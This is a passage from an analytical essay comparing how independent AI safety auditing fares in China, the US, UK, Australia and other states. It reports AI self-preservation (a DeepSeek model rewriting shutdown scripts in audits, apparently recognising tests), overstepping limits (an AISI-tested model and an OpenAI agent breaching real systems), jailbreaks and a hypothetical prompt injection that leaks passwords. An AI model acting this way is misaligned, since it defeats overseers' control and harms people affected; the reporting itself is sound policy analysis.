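In one case CAICT did name the model. Working with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes it examined in DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* also compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers, but treated material missing from the answers as evidence of censorship. CAICT's concern was that the model revealed too much, while the paper's was that it revealed too little. If CAICT's categories were partly political, both studies examined much the same behaviour.

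Shanghai AI Laboratory has more technical skill than most of the other evaluators. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of tests on Chinese and foreign models. But the laboratory also builds its own models, receives government support and does commercial work, so it may end up evaluating its competitors' models. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can legally demand early access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. This weakness comes partly from how China organised the field. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the government formed a coalition of existing institutions so that it would not have to choose among them.

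University researchers publish flaws too. A group at Peking University found that asking R1 for "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make it reason without stopping. Random characters sometimes had the same effect. A Chinese cybersecurity site covered the finding. It reflected badly on the country's most famous AI company, but it was of no use to a political opposition.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

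Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, comes closest to the outside auditor in the opening example. In late 2025 it launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The platform's first report tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

Concordia runs published tests on each model and calculates separate scores for capability and safety. Some tests measure dangerous knowledge, such as how to exploit a software flaw. Others measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, or whether it resists 31 kinds of jailbreak, which are tricks for getting around its safeguards. The most worrying models score high on dangerous knowledge and refuse few harmful requests.

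The platform names companies. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of the first report, says biological risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan models. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then improved in three of the four areas. Only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 against jailbreaks. A Beijing organisation published this comparison, in which two American companies did better than all their Chinese competitors and Tencent, one of China's most powerful firms, had one of the worst trends.

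In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Between the two reports, it launched a new version of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech, so the authorities do more than overlook this work.

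The most detailed audit, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026), tested the model with and without guardrails, the additional filters a company can put around a model. DeepSeek paid for the audit, but the fee did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not change or veto them.

The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 per cent of the relevant tests without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia warns that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown test as a test, so the 40 per cent figure may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Still, an audit that reports such figures and names the company is evidence against a blanket ban on scrutiny.

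Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine of these companies had released since 2021. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had published safety results that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had them by launch. Some of the other models may have been tested privately. Companies can have commercial reasons for not publishing results, and these figures do not show that the government prevented anyone from doing so.

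### How independent is Concordia?

Concordia's contract protected its findings from DeepSeek but not from the government. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, advises the World Artificial Intelligence Conference and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. He is also an expert for the national think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. Concordia wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. These connections probably help Concordia get a hearing from companies and officials, but they also give it a lot to lose.

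Concordia also has a commercial reason to soften its criticism, because it sells advice on AI safety and a company that dislikes one audit can hire someone else for the next. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose products they rated were also their customers.

The DeepSeek audit was commercially useful as well as critical. Concordia found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open-weight models in all five areas it tested. A week later, DeepSeek published its policy on releasing weights, which places the lightest conditions on models below that level. None of this suggests that Concordia adjusted its results, but a better test of its independence would be finding a model too dangerous to release when its client wanted to release it.

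Concordia's choice of topics matters more for the second prediction. The DeepSeek audit covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Safety researchers everywhere worry about these dangers, and a foreign organisation might well have chosen the same ones. They also threaten autocrats. The audit did not cover which facts the model conceals about Chinese politics, or how the police use AI.

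### Where a flaw has to go first

Someone in China who finds a flaw in an AI product may not be free to publish it. In July 2021, three government bodies issued rules on security vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in hardware or software that an attacker could exploit. Since September 2021, a company that learns of such a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Others who find one may report it to the ministry but do not have to.

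Suppose a researcher in Beijing finds that hidden text on a web page makes a Chinese AI agent send out its user's passwords. The researcher tells the company, which tells the ministry. The researcher normally has to wait for a fix before publishing the flaw, and would have to consult the company and go through the authorities to publish earlier. Even after the fix, the researcher may not publish a tool for exploiting the flaw. During major national events, the researcher needs the police ministry's consent to publish at all. Until the flaw is public, the researcher may not share it with a colleague in London, but could tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product.

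Much of this is normal safety practice. Researchers elsewhere also wait for a fix before publishing, so that they do not help criminals, and Google's bug-hunting team usually gives companies 90 days. Researchers can publish when that deadline expires, which puts pressure on slow companies, but the Chinese rules give them no such right. Under those rules, the state also learns of flaws before the public can protect itself. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how information from the ministry's database reaches bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, which carries out hacking abroad.

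The government has punished a company for reporting a software flaw late. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, an extremely serious flaw in software used all over the world, and told the American foundation that maintains the software, as the rules allowed. The industry ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later and suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about threats. The suspension is good evidence that the ministry wants to know about flaws early, but it is not evidence of censorship, since Log4Shell was world news by then.

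The rules fit AI models awkwardly. A password leak in an agent is clearly a vulnerability, but a model's knowledge of how to make a toxin may not be. Flaws in open models are also harder to fix because, as TC260 notes in Framework 3.0, developers cannot repair every downloaded copy. If officials treated a jailbreak of such a model as a vulnerability, they could argue that the researcher should keep waiting because no complete fix exists. Concordia's audit suggests that officials do not apply the rules so broadly, at least to overall success rates that give attackers little help.

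Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report major cybersecurity incidents to the state within an hour, and other network operators within four hours. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview cited by ChinAI that Chinese rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular adversarial testing and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

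### Watchdogs and whistleblowers

Citizens who wanted to set up an AI watchdog would have trouble doing so legally. Chinese nonprofits must register with the civil affairs authorities and usually need a state body to sponsor them. The sponsor shares the blame if something goes wrong, so it has little reason to take on a group that plans to examine the police. Since 2023, the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

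It is hard to get around this with foreign money. Even a foreign nonprofit that finds a Chinese partner has to send the funds for a temporary project through that partner's bank account, according to EconoTimes.

Registering as a company, as many social enterprises do, avoids the need for a sponsor but offers limited protection. The Unirule Institute, a liberal economics think tank in Beijing, operated partly through a consulting company. The authorities revoked that company's licence in 2018, and the institute closed the following year after officials declared it unregistered. Unirule had argued for market reforms and criticised the government for decades, so the authorities might treat an institute that tested chatbots differently.

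Employees of AI companies have to rely on general whistleblowing rules. In 2019 China's cabinet, the State Council, called for large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. Under rules from 2021, the market regulator can pay up to 1 million yuan for an important tip. An engineer who knows that a company faked its safety tests can therefore report it and might receive a reward.

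These protections cover people who report to the authorities. An engineer who gives the same documents to a journalist could face trade secret claims, and the state secrets law may apply if the model has government customers. The arrangement works reasonably well when the company has deceived the regulator, but badly when the regulator approved a model it knew was dangerous, because the whistleblower may then be reporting officials to their own colleagues.

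### What the public debate leaves out

Chinese people can openly discuss whether AI might destroy humanity. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, Chinese researchers who raise the subject can now cite *Qiushi*.

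If the debate is quieter in China than in the United States, censorship may not be the main reason. The Straits Times writes that warnings of an AI apocalypse seem remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. Lee describes a different debate, between a "control" side that worries about the Party's command over information and a "speed" side that wants AI in every factory and phone. The people who worry most about catastrophic risk have much less authority than either the security or the industrial bureaucracy.

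Some subjects seem to disappear from the debate. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined how Chinese online media covered four influential Western essays on advanced AI. The summaries were credible and conveyed the authors' urgency, but they often left out sensitive topics such as competition with the United States and Party control. Editors may have cut those passages out of fear, on instructions, or because they seemed less interesting to Chinese readers. We cannot tell which from the published summaries alone.

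### Complaints about companies and complaints about the state

Documented disputes over surveillance and censorship give a better idea of where tolerance ends. Few concern AI models, but most involve technologies or methods that an AI auditor would deal with.

| Critic | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guo Bing, a legal scholar | A wildlife park in Hangzhou that required season-ticket holders to scan their faces | He sued in 2019, and the courts made the park delete his data and pay him 1,038 yuan |
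| Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University | Face scanning at the entrance to her housing compound in Beijing | In 2020 the managers agreed to let residents get in by other means |
| Lao Dongyan | A government plan for a national internet ID | In 2024 the social network Weibo removed her post and blocked her from posting |
| Chen Mei and Cai Wei, two volunteers | Censorship of reports about Covid-19 | Police detained them in 2020 for archiving deleted articles online, and a court sentenced them to 15 months in prison |

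Lao's two complaints are the most useful comparison because the same respected professor objected to surveillance both times. She won her dispute with a property manager, but she was blocked from posting on Weibo after comparing the internet ID to a monitor on everyone's online behaviour. The second complaint also came four years later and concerned a national plan. She acted alone both times, and the government had asked for public comments on the ID plan, but neither fact was enough to protect her in the second case.

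Guo's case also led the Supreme People's Court to issue rules in 2021 that let residents refuse face scanning as the only way into their homes. The government could accept these rules because they restrained landlords and shops while doing little to restrain the police.

Chen and Cai's archive resembles a published list of what a chatbot hides, because both show people what someone decided they should not see. Their prison sentences would worry anyone planning such a list. However, police detained them in April 2020, an exceptionally tense time, and a technical paper with a few hundred readers might be treated more mildly. The arrest of the delivery rider Chen Guojiang is weaker evidence about AI criticism, because he had already organised a strike.

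Research on how the Chinese police use AI comes mostly from abroad. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and described which ordinary behaviour it flagged as suspicious. Wang cites a 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that China uses language models for minority languages to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities. No comparable public audit from inside China is widely known, possibly because police software is hard to obtain, examining it could break the secrecy laws, and nobody is offering grants for the work. These obstacles might keep audits rare even if the government never threatened researchers.

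Unlike research on police software, research on chatbot censorship is cheap and easy. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model and ask it about the Tiananmen protests, and many people at Chinese universities could do this research well. Yet the best-known studies again come mostly from abroad. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, for example, came out through a Swedish government agency. Lack of money or access cannot explain this gap. Some Chinese academics may find the subject dull or think the answer is obvious, but fear is a much more convincing explanation here than it is for police software. This is still an inference, since researchers who avoid a subject do not record why.

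### What "social supervision" gives citizens

Framework 3.0 lists "social supervision" alongside government regulation and industry self-discipline as a way of governing AI. It also criticises closed models because their developers alone set the safety rules and outsiders find the models hard to audit. Taken literally, these points sound like an argument for independent scrutiny.

In Chinese official language, social supervision usually means that the public and the press report problems to the authorities, who then decide what to do. Wang notes that China's proposals for governing AI internationally pay little attention to nongovernmental organisations, which fits this narrower meaning. The complaint about closed models is also convenient for China, since the leading American models are closed and many of the best Chinese ones are open. Still, officials have now written that outside auditing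 is desirable, and a Chinese researcher could quote them.

Under the 2023 generative AI measures, companies must provide a way to complain, and users can report violations to the regulator. People can also download an open model and test it themselves. But the framework is guidance, so it cannot give researchers a legal right to see a company's safety records or oblige a regulator to answer.

People harmed by AI can sue, though winning may be difficult. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under a recent Supreme People's Court opinion, providers are liable for harm from AI software only if they are at fault. According to the official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots.

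A requirement to prove fault is common in other countries and protects companies from paying for every wrong answer. But the company usually holds the evidence of fault, such as a warning from an engineer or a failed test. If CAICT tested the model and published the result without naming it, the claimant might not know that a warning existed. Public audits would therefore help consumers as well as researchers, by giving courts something to compare the company's conduct with.

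### The simple prediction and the refined one

Independent researchers in China can publish critical technical tests of companies' models, so the simple prediction that autocrats suppress independent scrutiny is wrong in this area. Concordia has repeatedly published critical results about named Chinese firms, and so have university researchers. DeepSeek is a particularly hard case for the prediction because, according to Graylin and colleagues, it is now partly state-owned and has the status of a national champion.

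What people manage to publish is better evidence of independence than whether the government could silence them. The government could close Concordia's Beijing office tomorrow, but it could do the same to any organisation in mainland China. If independence required being beyond the government's power to silence, China would have no independent scrutiny even if the authorities never interfered with anyone. That definition would make the prediction hold, but it would also make it almost impossible to test.

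The refined prediction, that autocrats tolerate critics who target companies or local officials, report upward and stay unorganised, fits the evidence considerably better. The permitted work is about companies, the vulnerability and whistleblowing rules direct findings to the state, and the proven cases of punishment involve national policy, censorship or labour organising. Lao's experience suggests that the target matters more than whether the critic is organised. The audit of DeepSeek is only modest evidence against the idea that national champions get special protection, because DeepSeek paid for it.

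These cases are few, and they are known because somebody reported them. In none of them did the authorities take down a technical audit of an AI model. There is proof that the authorities suppress work on related subjects, but the evidence on AI evaluation itself is that the government permits some kinds of work and nobody in China seems to do others. The refined prediction explains the missing work well, but a lack of funding and interest could explain part of it.

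Concordia could test the refined prediction with very little extra work. It already runs thousands of questions through Chinese models, and it could add a few hundred on politics, compare the answers in Chinese and English, and publish the results by company. If it did this and kept its place at next year's conference in Shanghai, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

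## Whether democracies and other autocracies show the same pattern

Democratic governments also test AI models in private, and Western AI companies withhold safety evidence, so neither practice is a sign of autocracy. To find out what is, one has to compare which safety work each state supports and what outsiders can publish there.

### Government testers in London and Washington

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a similar emphasis on cyberattacks and weapons.

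Concordia AI, the Beijing auditor, tested DeepSeek on much the same subjects, and an autocrat could adopt either institute's list with few changes.

Much of the testing is also confidential. In 2025 CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. CAISI told OpenAI privately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day. This closely resembles the private report in the opening example, except that OpenAI later chose to tell the public.

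AISI has published some findings that embarrass it. In August 2026 it reported a failure in its own testing, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. AISI had asked the Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported further unfavourable findings from tests of models before their release.

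Still, AISI is part of a government department, so ministers could stop it from publishing. Its openness shows that a democratic state sometimes releases unflattering results, but it doesn't show what outsiders can do.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, comes closer to being an independent auditor. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

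The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) leaves out some examples that made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Ordinary readers could therefore easily be more reassured than the reviewers were.

Anthropic could veto METR's review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change any conclusions. But DeepSeek had no veto over Concordia's audit, so on paper Concordia, in Beijing, was more independent of the company it audited than METR, in California. METR's reviewers also worked only from a document that Anthropic had written, while Concordia tested the model itself.

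Anthropic has since offered much better access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that a METR team would see roughly what an employee sees. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that the company gave up its veto. Under these terms, Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and how it designs its models. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

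More access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers have to trust METR about the evidence they cannot see. Anthropic said it made the cuts to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is commercial, and perhaps partly about safety, but it has nothing to do with protecting a government.

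METR has also criticised Anthropic without losing access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's evidence about the risk of AI automating research was inadequate, and that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. Five months later, Anthropic was giving METR's staff company laptops. But a company can still refuse to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of them could block the report, but each could redact its own information or quietly drop out.

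### What the law sends to officials and to the public

Laws can make disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to disclose safety information, though much of it goes only to officials.

| Law | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally | Each large developer's safety framework, a report on each new model, and from 2027 a yearly summary of incidents without names |
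| EU AI Act | Technical documents and reports of serious incidents | A summary of the training data and, under a voluntary code, shortened safety documents where necessary |

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot demand to see them. Developers may also cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the cuts. Much of SB 53, which an elected legislature passed, is therefore control-oriented AI safety.

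SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Like the Chinese whistleblowing rules, it does not protect employees who go to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, go further and can protect an employee who goes public after the authorities fail to act or when the danger is imminent.

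The AI Act also gives the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers. It is much less strict about the state's own AI. It exempts military and national security uses, and it puts police and border control systems in a part of the EU's register that the public cannot see.

### When the government is at fault

The difference between democracies and autocracies is much clearer when someone publishes evidence against the state. In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published an audit of London police trials of live facial recognition. They could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. The police, who had given them access, objected to their conclusions and kept using the technology, but both researchers went on working and publishing. Most research of this kind on the Chinese police comes from abroad.

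Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

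Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He also complained that the company had taken far too long to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). This is weak evidence of democratic openness, because any ruler might want to blame a foreign company.

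The emails are better evidence. A minister released them in November after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator who had left the governing party. They exposed the government's own delays, named the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia and described what that official told colleagues. Journalists at ABC News, the public broadcaster, had also obtained OpenAI's original message.

This scrutiny came late, though. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing its own records, and the public might otherwise never have heard of it. Australian governments also refuse many requests for documents.

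Victims of an earlier Australian scandal were able to organise. For several years the government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to demand welfare repayments that many people did not owe. Victims shared their stories through a website called #NotMyDebt, hundreds of thousands of people became part of a class action, and in 2023 an official inquiry criticised former ministers by name. After one woman criticised the scheme in the press, the government gave a journalist details of her welfare history, but she was not imprisoned and the campaign continued.

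### Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Russia

Vietnam, a one-party state like China, has a comprehensive AI law, its first, which took effect on 1 March 2026. After a serious incident, companies must fix the fault, suspend the system if necessary, and report through a portal overseen by the science ministry, according to *VIETNAM* (2026), a guide by the law firm Duane Morris. The law excludes AI used solely for defence, security or encryption (Digital Policy Alert, *National Assembly adopted Law on Artificial Intelligence including measures regarding prohibited acts*).

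It is too early to know how strictly Vietnam will enforce the law. Most systems that were already in use have until March 2027 to comply, and those in finance, health care and education have until September 2027.

There is more evidence about how Vietnam treats outside experts. Ngo Thi To Nhien ran a think tank that worked on replacing coal with cleaner energy, a policy the government had publicly adopted. Police arrested her in 2023, and a court later sentenced her to three and a half years in prison for appropriating official documents. Her case did not involve AI, but it suggests that working on a technical subject gives experts limited protection.

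Kazakhstan's AI law took effect on 18 January 2026. Owners classify the risk of their own systems (EY, 2025). The riskiest systems, in government bodies and critical sectors, must meet the cybersecurity requirements for state systems, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*.

Kazakhstan's AI law bans AI that manipulates people or detects their emotions without consent. Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan* reports that it also bans AI that creates and spreads "prohibited content". That phrase could cover both child abuse images and political satire, depending on what other laws prohibit. In 2025 a Kazakh court gave the satirist Temirlan Yensebek five years of restricted freedom over an Instagram post.

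Yet Kazakhstan gives people outside government some freedom to expose security failures. In February 2024 TSARKA, a private Kazakh cybersecurity company, publicised leaked files from a Chinese hacking contractor. The files suggested that hackers had been inside Kazakh telephone companies' systems for about two years. TSARKA stayed in business even though this reflected badly on the officials responsible for protecting those networks. However, the main culprit was foreign, as in the Medicare case.

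One Russian case involves the state's own AI. In 2020 a volunteer for Roskomsvoboda, a digital rights group, paid a seller about 16,000 roubles for a record of her own movements from Moscow's facial recognition cameras. The authorities brought a case against two police officers, so they accepted at least part of the complaint. By the end of 2022 they had declared Roskomsvoboda a "foreign agent", a label that brings heavy restrictions. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and was silencing many kinds of critics, so the camera investigation may not have been the reason for the label.

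The treatment of the police officers fits the refined prediction, which allows for complaints about junior officials. The later treatment of the group also fits, but it would fit almost any theory of autocracy.

### Does oil make scrutiny rarer?

If free resources such as oil revenue make restriction more attractive, Kazakhstan should restrict critics more than Vietnam, which has much less oil for the size of its economy. But Vietnam ranked lower in the 2025 press freedom index by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. Of 180 countries, Kazakhstan ranked 141st and Vietnam 173rd. Qatar, which is extremely rich in gas, ranked 79th, while China ranked 178th.

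Egorov and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, so these rankings do not refute their findings. Vietnam's ruling party controls the newspapers and would probably do so with or without oil. But anyone who used oil revenue alone to predict which autocracies tolerate AI audits would often be wrong.

The United Arab Emirates has both oil and a serious AI industry. In 2023, researchers including several at a state-backed AI university in Abu Dhabi published *Do-Not-Answer*, a set of 939 prompts that a safe model should refuse, and tested six models on them. An oil-rich autocracy thus supported public safety research, but all six models tested came from other countries.

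### Secrecy, profit, capacity and imitation

Imitation probably explains much of the new laws' content. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says Vietnam took many of its law's concepts from the EU AI Act. According to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, the science minister said the draft's safeguards drew on the EU and South Korea and its support for industry resembled Japan's.

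Even Vietnam's exemption for defence and security has a European counterpart. Kazakhstan's requirement for machine-readable labels on AI content resembles both European and Chinese rules, so it is hard to tell which influenced it. A government that copies a foreign law may not have considered its opponents, so these laws are weak evidence for the prediction that autocrats readily supply control-oriented safety.

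A lack of money and skill could easily explain why Vietnam and Kazakhstan have few published audits of advanced models. That explanation is weaker for China, where the missing studies of chatbot censorship would be cheap to do.

Company interests explain Anthropic's redactions, and perhaps why most results from CAICT, the Chinese state tester, are anonymous. They do not explain why Weibo blocked a law professor for criticising a national internet ID.

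Security secrecy is the hardest explanation to separate from politics, because a government can call almost anything a security matter. Democracies also punish leaks. In 2024 an Australian court sentenced David McBride, a former military lawyer, to more than five years in prison for giving journalists secret documents about the war in Afghanistan. The journalists' reports stayed public, and prosecutors decided not to charge the reporter they had been investigating.

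One way to test a claim that information must stay secret is to ask whether it would help an attacker. The Australian government released the date on which the prime minister's office heard about the Medicare portal breach. That date would not help an attacker, unlike instructions for breaking into the portal.

### What remains specific to autocracies

China's political test for chatbots is more distinctive than its confidential testing. The nearest American equivalent is a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. The order puts political pressure on AI companies, but it covers only federal purchases, so a company can still sell anyone else a model that fails the standard.

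Democracies differ most from China in what domestic critics risk when they expose senior officials, examine the state's own AI or bring its victims together. People in Britain and Australia have done all of these things and remained free to continue. In China, people who did similar things have lost their social media accounts or gone to prison, although few of those cases involved AI models.

But Britain and Australia are rich democracies with strong courts, and elections alone may not give critics the same protection. India holds competitive elections, yet it came 151st in the 2025 press freedom ranking, ten places below Kazakhstan.
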